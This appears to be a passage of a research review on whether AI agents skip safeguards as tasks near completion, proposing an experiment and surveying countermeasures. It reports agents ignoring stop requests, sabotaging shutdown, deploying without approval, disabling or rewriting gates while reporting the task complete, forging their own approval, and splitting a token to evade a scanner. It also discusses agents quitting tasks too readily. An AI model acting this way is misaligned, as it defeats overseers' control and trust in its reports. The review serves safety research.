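*Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, June 2026) reported a smaller test with live commands. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, both now old, had to check a server's disk space, memory, load and busiest programs, then write a summary. This usually took four commands. After the first or second command, the agent received a notice to halt, either in the command's output or as a message in the conversation.

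None of the 40 runs stopped after the stop request. The agents ran about 2.5 more commands on average, which was roughly the rest of the job. When the request appeared in a command's output, no agent mentioned it, so they may have overlooked it. When it came as a message, all 20 agents acknowledged it but still finished the job. Munirathinam points out that some may have been wrapping up rather than defying the request.

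The two timings differ by only one command, both in the work remaining and in the length of the run so far. No agent stopped at either point, so the results can't show whether the timing mattered. When Munirathinam repeated the test with only the later timing, Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 runs and GPT-4o-mini again stopped in none.

When agents that hadn't started work saw a login notice prohibiting AI agents, GPT-4o-mini withdrew in all 20 trials and Gemini in 11 of 20. Being in the middle of a task therefore seems to have made GPT-4o-mini much less obedient, but not Gemini. The comparison is rough because the notices differed in wording and placement.

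*When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) varied the timing more widely, but interrupted agents with changes to the task instead of orders to stop. The study added a new or corrected requirement 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the way through a recorded web task. Claude Opus 4.5 completed the changed task 47.3% of the time after the earliest interruption and 57.0% after the latest, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 47.3% to 42.4%. The published results for several other models contain identical rows, so they are hard to rely on. An agent set on finishing its original task should do worse with late changes, and Opus did better, but success here depends on an agent's skill as well as its willingness to change course.

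### Unfinished tasks and unclear instructions

*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) provides the best-known evidence that agents resist being stopped. In more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models, several models sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to complete a simple task. Some did so in up to 97% of trials despite an explicit instruction not to interfere. The rate depended heavily on the model and on how clear and strong the instruction was. Surprisingly, models obeyed the instruction less when it was in the system prompt, where operators normally put standing rules, than when it was in the user's message.

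Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* offers a simpler explanation for the results of Palisade Research's earlier version of this test. In Google DeepMind's adaptation, an agent requests maths problems one at a time and must submit all its answers at the end. The third problem comes with a warning that the next request will shut the agent down. Complying means making that request immediately, even though the agent then can't submit its answers.

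Gemini 2.5 Pro complied with shutdown in 7% of 1,000 runs when it had no advance instruction about it, and in 84% when it was instructed to allow it. When the instructions stated that shutdown took priority over everything else, it complied every time, as did OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. Google DeepMind concludes that the models had conflicting instructions and no clear way to tell which took priority. However, Palisade's clarified instructions reduced the resistance without eliminating it.

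Two readers objected in the comments. One thought the earlier instruction to allow shutdown was already fairly clear, so the model's resistance was still odd. Another argued that a stronger instruction can override a model's reasons for avoiding shutdown, so compliance doesn't show that it had none. Both sides accept that the unfinished task gave the model a reason to resist, which is the point relevant to how close the task is to completion.

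In a further experiment, the shutdown instruction came only after the agent had submitted its answers. All three models complied every time, even with the original, less clear wording. But this only compares unfinished work with finished work. The warning in the main test always came with the third problem, so the results don't show whether an agent with one problem left would resist more than an agent with ten.

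Unclear priorities may also explain some of the non-compliance in ShutdownMod. Its shutdown instructions listed postponing and refusing among the available commands and didn't state that a stop request outranked the task. On SWE-chat, 70.5% of non-compliant replies used one of those two commands. This explanation fits the benchmarks less well, because most non-compliant agents there ignored the listed commands and continued with the task.

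## How to measure the effect of nearness

None of the experiments described so far changed only the amount of work an agent had left. Researchers could do this with the release example by giving every agent the same history and the same approval rule, but leaving some with 30 more steps and others with one. They would first need a measure of violations that adjusts for how many chances each agent had to commit one.

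### Violations per opportunity

Raw counts of skipped approvals can overstate the effect of nearness, because agents may need more approvals late in a task. Suppose a company searches its agents' logs and finds two skipped approvals in the first half of a task and eight in the second. If the agents needed approval 20 times in the first half and 80 times in the second, they skipped 10% of approvals in both.

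The violation hazard corrects for this. At the $k$th opportunity in a task, the estimate is

$$\hat{h}_k = \frac{V_k}{N_k},$$

where $N_k$ is the number of runs that reach that opportunity without an earlier violation, and $V_k$ is the number of those runs in which the agent violates the safeguard there. An agent that stops and reports that it can't get approval counts in $N_k$ but not in $V_k$. A run that crashes before approval falls due counts in neither.

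The hazard covers only the first violation in each run, because agents tend to copy their own earlier actions and later violations may only repeat the first. If an agent skips approval in all five regions of a release, a simple count adds five violations, four of them after the first region. Researchers can report separately how often an agent that has already broken a rule breaks it again.

### Which runs reach the late steps

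The hazard can still mislead, because the runs that reach a late opportunity may differ from those that don't. This is called survivorship.

Suppose half of 100 runs use a careless agent that skips 40% of approvals, and half use a careful one that skips 2%. At the first approval, 21 runs (21%) contain a violation. Removing them leaves 30 careless and 49 careful runs, which produce about 13 violations at the second approval, or 16%. The hazard falls because careless runs make up a smaller share of those remaining, although neither agent has changed.

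The bias can also go the other way. Careful agents run more checks, so they may run out of budget more often, which would leave mostly hasty agents at the end. The hazard would then rise even if nearness had no effect.

*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) adapts the marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one marshmallow now or wait and get two. At each of 20 steps, an agent could take a small reward and end the game, or wait for a larger one at the end. Agents took the small reward at the first step in 6.2% of 84,540 runs with eight models that are now old. Based on the published totals, an agent still waiting after that had an average chance of only about 0.7% of taking it at each remaining step.

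This doesn't show that individual agents became more patient, because the least patient combinations of model and role left the game first. The odds of taking the small reward were 8.65 times as high for agents assigned the role of a child as for those assigned the role of an adult. The hazard also followed a different pattern in each model, staying nearly flat for GPT-4o-mini, peaking early for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and peaking both early and late for Llama 3.1 8B.

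Taking the small reward meant giving up the main goal, so the game provides little evidence about shortcuts near completion. But it shows why a study of nearness should report each model separately.

### A term for each possible cause

Bogdanov and colleagues analysed their data with a discrete-time hazard model. Each step of each run, up to the agent's first claim of the small reward, is one row of data. A logistic regression estimates how each condition changes the odds of a claim at a given step.

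Their version has a separate baseline for every step, which can't distinguish elapsed length from nearness. The game always lasted 20 steps, so more steps played always meant fewer left. A version for safeguards would use one row per opportunity and a term for each possible cause:

$$\log\frac{h_{ij}}{1-h_{ij}} = \alpha + \beta_W W_{ij} + \beta_L L_{ij} + \beta_D D_{ij} + \beta_B B_{ij} + \beta_O O_{ij}.$$

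Here $h_{ij}$ is the hazard at opportunity $j$ in run $i$, and $\alpha$ is a baseline for the model and task. $W$ is the number of steps of work remaining, $L$ is the elapsed length, $D$ is the amount of text since the rule last appeared, and $B$ is the remaining budget. $O$ is 1 if something blocks the permitted route and 0 otherwise.

If nearness itself increases violations, $\beta_W$ should be negative. If it were −0.03, going from 30 remaining steps to one would multiply the odds of a violation by $e^{0.87}$, or about 2.4. An agent that skipped 2% of approvals with 30 steps left would skip about 4.6% with one step left.

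This formula assumes a steady rise, but the betting experiments found a jump in the last round, so it is safer to estimate a separate effect for each tested amount of remaining work. The causes may also combine, so the model needs a product term such as $W \times O$, which would show whether nearness matters more when the agent meets an obstacle. *Time-To-Inconsistency (2025)*, a study of when chatbots start to contradict themselves, found that the risk changed over the conversation, and it warns against assuming that a cause multiplies the risk by the same factor throughout.

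Researchers can't estimate this model well from ordinary logs, because the work remaining and the length of the run so far usually change together. They have to vary the causes deliberately.

### Changing one thing at a time

In the proposed experiment, every agent completes the same 36 steps before it needs approval to deploy. The experimenter varies only how many routine steps, such as updating settings in other regions, remain once the new version is live (30, 10 or 1).

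The experimenter can vary nearness by adding work after the approval step rather than moving the approval earlier. Moving it would also shorten the history and reduce the effort already spent, and it would create a survivorship problem because more runs would fail before a late approval than before an early one. Adding work makes the plan that the agent reads at the start longer, so the experimenter pads the shorter plans to the same length.

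The other causes then vary independently of the remaining work:

- **History:** the experimenter either leaves the history as it is or pads it with long, uneventful build logs. Logs are better than small talk, because a change of subject may affect the agent separately from length.
- **Rule:** a message just before the deployment either restates the approval rule or gives other information of the same length.
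- **Route:** the approver either answers or is away.
- **Displayed progress:** the checklist groups the finished and remaining work differently, so that the job looks either half done or almost complete. For example, it can show ten server updates as one item or as ten. Both versions are true, so the agent has no false figure to discover.

Together with the three amounts of remaining work, this gives $3 \times 2 \times 2 \times 2 \times 2 = 48$ combinations. Each run gets one at random.

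The step budget should be generous in every condition, perhaps 500 further steps, because with a limit of 35, an agent with 30 steps of work left would have almost no slack, while an agent with one step left would have plenty. A smaller set of runs can use a lower limit to measure the effect of the budget itself.

It's also worth checking that the agents noticed the change. BAGEN asked separate copies of a run about remaining cost, and the same method works here. If copies with 30 steps left and copies with one step left give the same estimate of how much work remains, the experiment hasn't tested whether feeling close to the end matters.

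Researchers can also run a control in which approval is optional. Suppose agents skip an optional approval 40% of the time with 30 steps left and 60% of the time with one step left, but skip a required approval 1% of the time in both cases. Nearness would then make agents less inclined to ask for approval without making them break the rule. Without this control, a researcher might conclude that nearness has no effect.

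The experiment should also compare two kinds of check. One is a test run that always takes ten minutes and always passes, so it only delays the agent. The other is an approval that also takes ten minutes but is refused 10% of the time, and the agent knows this. The earlier calculation of expected rewards suggests that nearness will have a larger effect on skipping the approval. If only the delay mattered, nearness should have the same effect on both checks.

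### What each explanation predicts

The table gives the predictions of each explanation in its simplest form. In the last row, the staging copy also has a visible fault, such as a broken image on the home page, that doesn't block the release or add to the agent's work.

| Change, with everything else the same | Nearness itself | Lost rules | Pressure to finish | Weaker checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
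| One step left instead of 30 | More skipping | No change | No change | No change |
| Longer history | No change | More skipping | No change | No change |
| Rule restated | No change | Less skipping | No change | No change |
| Approver away | No change | No change | More skipping | No change |
| Checklist looks almost complete | More skipping, if the agent relies on the list | No change | No change | More skipping |
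| Visible fault in the staging copy | No change | No change | No change | Less skipping |

The clearest test of nearness uses the runs in which the approver is available and the agent has just read the rule. If skipping still rises as the remaining work falls from 30 steps to one, lost rules and pressure to finish can't easily explain it. Weaker checking is harder to exclude, because a job with little left to do may also look finished. The last two rows vary how the checklist looks and whether the staging copy has a fault. If an agent skips more with one step left under all of these conditions, weaker checking is an unlikely cause.

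The simple predictions could all be wrong because the causes interact. For example, agents might skip 1% of approvals at every distance when the approver is available, but when the approver is away, deploy without approval in 15% of runs with 30 steps left and 30% with one step left. Nearness would then have no effect by itself but would roughly double the effect of an obstacle. This would matter to an operator, but an experiment in which the approver was always available would not detect it.

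### Replayed and live runs

Prefix replay suits most of this experiment because it skips the first 36 steps and gives every model the same history. A model that makes more mistakes early is therefore still included in the late comparison.

Replay doesn't remove survivorship completely, because a recording can only supply a late prefix if the original run got that far. The experimenter should therefore use the same recordings for all three amounts of remaining work and edit only the plan. The edited plan must not contradict earlier messages, one of which might mention that only one step remains after deployment. In *StepSafe*, Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) similarly built training data by pairing each unsafe run with a safe one that had the same goal and opening but differed in a single detail, such as a permission or recipient.

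In ShutdownMod, Biyani and colleagues usually scored a single reply to a stop request. One reply may be too few to test whether an agent asks for approval, because it might reasonably look at the server first. The replay should continue with simulated tools until the agent asks for approval, tries to deploy or stops. An attempted deployment should count as a deployment even if the tool rejects it, and Gu and colleagues use the same rule for irreversible actions.

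A model might behave differently with a history it didn't write, so researchers still need a smaller set of live runs. If replay shows a large effect of nearness and live runs show none, they should suspect the edited recordings first.

### Scoring by code or by model

A program can classify most cases by checking whether a valid approval came before the deployment command. But a person or another model has to read the messages to detect whether an agent hid known bugs from the approver.

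Jia and colleagues compared the two methods. Their code checked whether an agent had called any tool on a list of unsafe tools, and four models judged the complete runs. The code's verdicts matched each judge's about 81% to 85% of the time, slightly less often than the judges' verdicts matched one another. In scenarios about human supervision, the judges usually found more unsafe runs than the code did, probably because an agent can evade supervision without calling a tool on the list. The code usually found more in scenarios about wrong goals and side effects.

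Small errors by a judge can hide a small effect. Suppose the true violation rates are 1% and 2%, and a judge catches every violation but also flags 2% of the safe runs. The measured rates would be about 3% and 4%, so a doubling would look like an increase of a third. A judge that flagged safe actions more often near the end of a run would be worse, because it could make nearness appear to have an effect when it has none.

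Code should therefore produce the main result. A model can look for poor or misleading approval requests, as long as its input leaves out how much work remained. People should then read everything it flags and a sample of the rest.

### Agents that recognise a test

Agents may behave better when they recognise a test. If they become more or less likely to recognise one as they near the end of a task, that change could hide an effect of nearness or be mistaken for one.

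Biyani and colleagues found that their inserted stop requests made recordings look more artificial. Two outside models put the average probability that a session was a test at 0.43 for the original developer sessions and 0.79 once the stop exchange was included. The same models gave transcripts from real deployments an average of 0.81, so these figures mean little by themselves and are more useful for comparing conditions.

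Approvals have an advantage over stop requests because they are an ordinary part of a release, so the experimenter doesn't have to insert a strange message. Outside models can still estimate how artificial each version looks. If their estimates differ between runs with 30 steps left and runs with one, the recordings need more work. It is better not to ask the agent being tested during the run, because the question would suggest a test.

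### What existing datasets record

Using existing collections of unsafe runs is cheaper than running a new experiment, but few contain the data needed to estimate a hazard. *DriftNet (2026)*, which presents a detector for agents led astray by planted instructions, describes several such collections. ATBench labels only whole runs. TrajAD marks a single mistaken step, and StepShield marks the step at which an agent starts to go rogue. TraceSafe inserts a risk into one step of a fixed recording.

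The positions of inserted failures can't show where agents naturally fail. *HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) contains 596 runs averaging 24 steps, with 978 labelled risky steps. One of its categories covers skipping a necessary confirmation or check, which is close to the subject here. But for most of the unsafe runs, a model proposed places to insert a failure and the researchers sampled one to three of them, so a cluster near the end would reflect how they built the dataset.

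Models are also poor at locating violations. In the most detailed *HINTBench* test, which also required naming the type of failure, no model in the main comparison scored above 37 out of 100, while people scored 73. An answer counted as correct if it was within three steps of the right one. This margin is reasonable for testing a monitor but too coarse to distinguish one remaining step from four.

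People do better, though not perfectly. In *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026), pairs of reviewers identified the first hazardous step in runs from three benchmarks. They chose the same step in 80% to 88% of cases, depending on the benchmark, and were within one step of each other in 90% to 95%. This level of agreement is good enough for comparing the first and last thirds of a run, but less suited to measuring effects confined to the last step.

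Researchers must also choose which step to label as the failure. Gu and colleagues mark three steps in each unsafe run: the first visible sign of risk, the action that breaks the rule, and the last point at which someone could prevent the harm. An agent might write a deployment script without an approval check at step 20 and run it at step 38. Labeling the first sign would make this an early failure, even though the agent didn't break the rule until late in the run. The hazard calculation should use the action that breaks the rule, with the first sign reported separately.

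*JANUS (2026)* comes closer to providing a denominator, because it also labels decision points in safe runs. Its 75,180 examples are partial runs that GPT-5.5 labelled as safe, unsafe or potentially unsafe. But the labels describe where a run seems to be heading, so a safe label doesn't mean that the agent had a safeguard to follow at that point. A dataset for this question would need to mark every step where a safeguard applied, including those where the agent complied. In the proposed experiment, the researchers already know where the safeguard applies because they place the approval themselves.

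### How many replies are enough

Violations are rare in many of these tests, so the experiment has to be large. To compare violation rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the number of independent replies needed in each condition is roughly

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}.$$

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, meaning a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no effect. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. Distinguishing a rate of 1% from 2% takes about 2,300 replies per condition. With 300, the experiment could reliably detect a rise from 1% to about 5%, but not a much smaller one.

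Replies to the same task also tend to resemble each other, because some projects tempt an agent more than others. With $m$ replies per task and a within-task correlation of $\rho$, the required number grows by a factor of

$$1 + (m-1)\rho.$$

With ten replies per task and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9, so each condition needs about 4,400 replies from 440 tasks. Biyani and colleagues accounted for this correlation in their error estimates by resampling whole tasks instead of single replies.

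The 4,400 figure applies when each condition uses different tasks. If every task appears in both conditions, differences between tasks partly cancel out. In the best case, where replies to a task are as similar across conditions as within them, the requirement drops to about 2,100. The proposed experiment uses the same recordings for every amount of remaining work, so it should benefit from this cancellation.

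Researchers can measure the average effect of nearness by pooling all the runs with 30 steps left and comparing them with all the runs with one step left. With 4,400 replies at each of the three distances, the full design needs 13,200 replies, or 275 for each of its 48 combinations. Testing whether an obstacle changes the effect of nearness requires more data. Detecting a one-point change in the effect takes about four times as many replies as detecting a one-point average effect, assuming similar violation rates.

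Researchers could save money by choosing tasks in which agents often break the rules. Distinguishing a 10% violation rate from a 20% rate takes only about 200 replies per condition. But the surest way to get such high rates is to block the permitted route, and the results might not apply to an ordinary release where an approver is available.

Some models may never skip the approval. After 300 replies without a violation, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, so finding no violations at any distance wouldn't rule out a small effect of nearness. Testing many models also raises the risk of a false positive. If researchers test seven models separately at the 5% level and nearness affects none of them, there is about a 30% chance that at least one will appear affected. They should decide which comparison matters most before they see the results.

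## Countermeasures in training and in the agent's software

Developers can make agents less likely to skip safeguards by, for example, repeating a rule just before it applies or having software block unapproved deployments. Researchers designed most of these remedies for agents that lose track of rules or feel pressure to finish, and their tests didn't vary how much work the agent had left. Some remedies, especially a gate that works the same way at every step, might also weaken any effect of being close to completion, but this is untested.

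### Restoring lost rules

Shen and colleagues found that agents often overlooked a safety condition they had read much earlier, and built STAR-Guard as a remedy. Whenever the user sends a message, a language model checks whether the message contains a safety condition that should still apply later. If so, the model stores the condition, what it covers and which action triggers it. For "back up this file before deleting it", the trigger is deleting that file. When the user later asks the agent to resume the task, another model call finds the stored conditions that match and adds them to that request.

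STAR-Guard's other layer is ordinary code that checks each tool call before it runs. If the agent tries to delete the file without a backup, the code makes the backup, confirms that it worked and then allows the deletion. A backup of a different file doesn't count. The code blocks the call if the user has banned the action outright or if it can't do the missing step.

With both layers, GPT-5.5's unsafe completions fell from 12.4% to zero in 515 runs, and its safe completions rose from 76.3% to 94.0%, so the guard made the agent safer without stopping it from working. The guard was less effective for the weakest model, Llama-3.1-8B, which still finished unsafely in 7.2% of runs.

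Shen and colleagues tested each layer separately on a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, and compared them with simpler remedies.

| Remedy, tested on Qwen3.5-4B | Safe completions | Unsafe completions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0% | 31.1% |
| General reminder to follow earlier requirements | 50.5% | 28.0% |
| Summary of the conversation | 56.9% | 35.3% |
| Keyword search for relevant earlier messages | 57.5% | 16.5% |
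| Restoring the specific rule | 76.3% | 4.3% |
| Checking each action | 77.1% | 2.1% |
| STAR-Guard (both layers) | 81.2% | 1.9% |

The general reminder barely helped, probably because it doesn't specify which rule applies. Checking each action was almost as safe without restoring the rule as with it, so most of the improvement didn't depend on the model's memory.

These results may not carry over fully to the release example. Every scenario required one step before one risky action on the same object, and the code could usually do that step itself. The code can't approve a release on a person's behalf, so it could only block the deployment. In addition, STAR-Guard looks for rules in the user's messages, while the release agent reads the approval rule in a project file.

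Training a model to remember instructions could help it follow rules from any source, as long as they are still in the context window. OpenAI reports that a model with this training stayed aligned through longer runs. But the company changed several safeguards at about the same time, so it's hard to say how much the training contributed.

### Asking the agent for its reasons

Lee and colleagues, who studied agents told not to leave a task unfinished, also tested whether a user's attention would reduce violations. A scripted user replied each time the agent marked a step of its plan as complete or tried to stop. The reply was a notice that the user hadn't responded, a simple "continue", an expression of trust, or a question asking whether the agent was confident in what it had just done, and why.

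| Condition | Violations, three open models | Violations in the release task, same models | Violations, GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| No user, no added persistence | 38.9% | 66.7% | 0% |
| No user, added persistence | 68.8% | 97.9% | 27.1% |
| User who expresses trust | 65.3% | 95.8% | 6.2% |
| User who says to continue | 48.6% | 85.4% | 6.2% |
| Silent user | 47.2% | 68.8% | 16.7% |
| User who asks why | 41.7% | 70.8% | 2.1% |

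All four conditions with a user included the added persistence. With a questioning user, the open models' violation rate fell from 68.8% to 41.7%, close to the rate without the added persistence. The questions did not lower performance on a separate set of hard optimisation problems, where agents scored 76.5 with a questioning user and an average of 76.0 in the other three user conditions.

The questions may have contributed little, however. With a silent user, the rate had already fallen to 47.2%, and that drop makes up about four-fifths of the improvement. In all the runs with a user, the harness also held the agent's first change to a file or database until the user approved it, which may have made the agent more cautious. With 144 runs in each condition, the gap of 5.5 percentage points between the silent and questioning users could be due to chance. In the release task, the questioning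 user did no better than the silent one, and the open models still broke the rule in 70.8% of runs.

When the user told the open models that they were trusted and should "just handle it", the violation rate was nearly as high as with no user. Operators should probably avoid encouraging an agent this way while an approval is outstanding.

Few people will want to question an agent after every step, so Lee and colleagues also tried instructing the agent to keep a running record of what it was doing, why, and which file, result or instruction each decision was based on. In Gemma 4 31B, gpt-oss-20b and GPT-5.6 Luna, this lowered violations from 51.4% to 35.4%, while questioning by a user lowered them to 25.0%.

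The record had very different effects on the three models. It cut GPT-5.6 Luna's violation rate to 2.1%, the same rate as with a questioning user. But gpt-oss-20b wrote the record in all 48 runs and still broke the rules in 54.2% of them, the same rate as without it. The instruction may look slightly better than it is, because the researchers chose it from three wordings for its strong result, although the three didn't differ reliably.

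### Hiding the pressure from the planner

Another way to deal with pressure is to keep it from reaching part of the agent, which Jiang and Tang call pressure isolation. They split the agent in two, so that the part that planned the work didn't receive the urgent messages or deal directly with the failed attempts.

This countermeasure helped Gemini 2.5 Pro the most. Under high pressure, the average share of rules the model followed rose from 0.468 to 0.558, recovering about 40% of the drop caused by pressure. GPT-4o's average rose by only 0.016, about a tenth of its drop, and the share of goals it reached fell from 0.690 to 0.632.

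GPT-4o followed slightly fewer safety rules when it was asked to criticise its own plan before acting, and also when the rules were stated more prominently. But stating the rules more prominently raised the share of rules that Qwen3-32B followed from 0.328 to 0.409, while pressure isolation raised it only to 0.354. All of these models are now old, and the results give little reason to expect one remedy to work best for every model.

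Hiding pressure from the planner can also hide facts it needs. In the release example, the harness could leave out a manager's complaint that the release is late, but it should still include the fact that the approver is on holiday, so the agent can find a deputy or stop.

### Permission to stop

An agent under pressure to finish a task may also need to know that it is allowed to quit. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025), Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues gave 12 models the option to quit in 144 simulated tasks with unclear instructions. For example, a user asks an agent to send all their Bitcoin to the address saved in a note, but the note contains two addresses. The transfer can't be reversed, so the user could lose all the Bitcoin if the agent guesses wrong.

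Telling the models that they could quit raised their average safety score by only 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 3. A stricter instruction raised it by 0.40 and lowered the average helpfulness score by just 0.03. That instruction required agents to quit if they couldn't rule out harm from any available action or lacked the information to act safely, but not if they could first gather that information safely.

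Under the stricter instruction, Claude Sonnet 4's safety score rose from 1.01 to 2.22, but it quit 72% of the tasks. GPT-5 quit only 12%, and its score rose from 1.78 to 2.11. Helpfulness fell only slightly, but the researchers used tasks in which going ahead was often risky. In ordinary work, an agent that quit too readily would lose much more helpfulness.

*DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could stop when they should and continue when they should. Its 97 tasks involve analysing problems in manufacturing and other industries. At certain points, a check determines whether the next analysis would be valid. For instance, if a measuring gauge is too unreliable, the agent shouldn't use its readings to work out what causes the variation in a product. The same decision appears in different versions of a task, with data that pass the check in one and fail it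 in another.

With the normal instructions, 13 models continued in 92% of the matched decisions where continuing was correct, but stopped or changed course in only 19% of those where they should have. In 174 of the errors, the agent correctly recorded a failed check and then ran the analysis that the failure ruled out. The scoring is strict, since running a forbidden analysis counts as an error even if the agent never uses it. Experts who read a sample of reports from 11 of the models estimated that agents relied on invalid evidence in 47% of the cases where they should have stopped or changed course.

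Peng and colleagues then told the agents that a justified stop counts as completing the task and that continuing after a failed check earns no credit. GPT-6 Astra's correct stops rose from 23% to 79%, but its correct continuations fell from 82% to 67%. In each run of the benchmark, the agent should stop or change course at 52 decisions and continue at 248, so the model gained about 29 correct stops and lost about 37 correct continuations per run. That could be worthwhile for a release, where going ahead wrongly may do much more harm than waiting, but not if every unnecessary stop delayed an urgent repair.

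Other models responded differently. Claude Fable 5.1's correct stops rose from 17% to 44% and its correct continuations didn't fall, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's correct stops stayed at 23%. Even with permission to stop, 12 of the 13 models stopped correctly less than half the time, so the belief that they had to finish can't fully explain their errors.

In a follow-up with two models, the researchers replaced the permission with a statement of the rules for each check. DeepSeek V4 Pro's correct stops rose by 25 percentage points, and its correct continuations hardly changed. With the same statement, GPT-6 Astra's correct continuations fell by 42 points, with no clear gain in correct stops. Adding automatic reminders raised DeepSeek's correct stops by another five points, which could be due to chance. Operators should therefore test any of these instructions on the model they plan to use, and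 include some tasks that it ought to finish.

### Gates that enforce the order of steps

Aviation rules tell pilots to abandon a landing if the approach is unstable. The limits are set in advance, so pilots don't have to decide at the last minute how much deviation is acceptable. But pilots enforce the rule themselves, and they usually land anyway. A software check near the end of an agent's task can be more effective because it can block the action.

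Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, built Agent-C, a system that enforces rules about the order of an agent's steps. A developer writes the rules in a formal language. In a shop's customer service, for example, an agent must identify the customer before opening an order, and the order must belong to that customer. Before each tool call runs, a logic solver checks whether adding it to the record of earlier calls would break a rule. If it would, the system has the model produce a different call.

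The researchers tested Agent-C on simulated customer service for a shop and an airline. The share of GPT-5's runs that followed all the rules rose from 83.7% to 100%, and the share that also completed the task rose from 66.1% to 70.6%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also improved on both measures. Because the design guarantees that agents follow whatever rules the developer has encoded, the rise in completed tasks is more informative than the perfect compliance. It suggests that steering an agent to the right next step can help it finish. The main drawback was that tasks took longer, by 44% for Qwen3-32B.

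*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) reports much worse results on tasks from the same benchmark. A language model reviewed each proposed action and could send it back with a criticism. The reviewer caught up to 94% of the actions that broke the rules, but agents reached the goal without a violation in at most 5.3% of runs in any setting, and the system used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens.

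Safe success was rare even without the reviewer, at between 0% and 2.6%, so the reviewer isn't the main reason for the low rate. Both models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, were small and often failed the tasks anyway. Runs in which the reviewer rejected an action but nothing else went wrong reached the goal 18.7% of the time, compared with 21.3% for runs with no rejections or tool errors. These figures include goals reached by breaking rules, but they suggest that rejections alone didn't make the agents much less likely to reach the goal.

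The bigger problem was the failures the reviewer missed. In the shop tasks, over 93% of GPT-OSS-20B's safety failures involved made-up information, such as a customer's identity. In one run without a reviewer, a customer was reluctant to share personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The shop's system accepted these details, and the agent gained access to an account. A model that reads only the text of a request may not detect invented details. Sah and colleagues propose having software check whether each identifier appeared in an earlier tool result instead.

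Weaker models alone don't explain the difference between the two studies. Qwen3-8B is smaller than both models in the other study, yet Agent-C raised the share of shop tasks it completed within the rules from 11.3% to 42.1%. Kamath and colleagues also tested a guard that used a language model as a judge. With Qwen3-32B, this guard lowered the share of shop tasks completed within the rules from 25.5% to 9.6%, while Agent-C raised it to 53.3%. A gate can therefore help or hinder the work depending on how it checks actions and what it does after rejecting one.

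### Why a block alone can fail

An agent learns from a block what it can't do, but not how to finish properly. In one successful airline run, the reviewer rejected a booking change because the agent hadn't verified the customer's identity. The agent asked for a passport number, or an email address and postcode, and then completed the change safely. This worked because the reviewer named the missing step and the customer was there to provide the information.

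More attempts don't help an agent that has no such alternative. Sah and colleagues let an action through after three rejections so that the run could continue. Only 28 runs reached that point, and only one of them reached the goal. The reviewer gave the same reason all three times in these runs. Letting the action through is also a bad policy for a real release, since an agent could deploy without approval by asking repeatedly.

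A persistent agent may also tamper with the gate. The deployment in Lee and colleagues' release task already had a gate, but the agent could edit the files that contained it. Some agents turned it off in the settings, and one rewrote its code in the deployment script and reported that the task was complete. The gate therefore has to run under an account that the agent can't control.

Proof of approval needs the same protection. Kamath and colleagues added a tool that records when a user has confirmed an action, so that a rule can require this record before the action runs. But if the agent calls the tool itself, the record may show only that the agent claimed to have confirmation. The inbox agent that wrote its own approval could satisfy such a rule.

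Software can't prevent some mistakes by blocking a step. In many of Peng and colleagues' tasks, the agent already had all the data it needed to run the forbidden analysis, so locking away later data couldn't prevent it. Before a release, software can require a passing test report, but it can't easily check whether the tests covered the part of the website that matters most.

### Monitoring the whole trajectory

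A gate that checks one action at a time can miss a violation spread over several. OpenAI paused internal access to its long-running model after the model split an access token into disguised fragments to get past a scanner. It then built a monitor that follows the whole trajectory. If the monitor detects signs that the model is getting around a restriction, it can pause the session and alert the user, who reviews what happened and can let the work continue if it was a false alarm.

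OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged everything they missed to be low-severity. It reported no serious circumvention in the first several weeks after restoring access. The results are encouraging, but OpenAI didn't publish detection rates, and the model didn't always repeat its earlier behavior in the replays.

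The label "low-severity" also covers some worrying behavior. In one case, the model ran a command to kill every process on the machine that it had permission to stop. The command timed out, so it did no damage, but a monitor that missed it might also miss one that worked. In another case, the model tried without good reason to log in to other employees' computing jobs.

A monitor can also pause work too often. If each step had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the monitor would interrupt about 33% of 40-step runs at least once ($1 - 0.99^{40}$). OpenAI deliberately made the first version of its monitor cautious and has since been reducing unnecessary interruptions.

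The person who receives the alert may also be subject to a goal gradient. Jhang and Lynch found that people resent interruptions when they are close to finishing, so a user who expects the release to go live in a minute may dismiss a warning too quickly. Sending alerts to someone who isn't waiting for the release would reduce this risk.

### Changing what training rewards

Training could make an agent less likely to attempt a bad action that software would otherwise have to block. Igbinedion and colleagues used training to reduce context anxiety, in which a model expresses worry that it lacks the capacity to finish. They collected Tower of Hanoi solutions from several models and kept only the correct ones without anxious statements. Fine-tuning on these reduced context anxiety by more than half.

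Fine-tuning on the selected solutions also improved accuracy more than fine-tuning on all the correct ones, so it seems less likely that the model just stopped mentioning its worries while still giving up early. But the puzzle had no safeguards to skip, and the worry was about running out of space, so the experiment doesn't show that training would stop an agent from skipping a check because little work remains.

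Developers could also reward an agent for following the procedure as well as for finishing. Whether this would remove a reason to skip late checks depends on how they combine the two rewards. In the earlier example, asking for approval costs the agent an average of $a q^d R$, where $a$ is the chance of refusal, $q$ the chance of getting each remaining step right, $d$ the number of steps left and $R$ the reward for finishing. If training adds a fixed bonus $b$ for asking, the agent gains by asking only when

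$$b > a q^d R.$$

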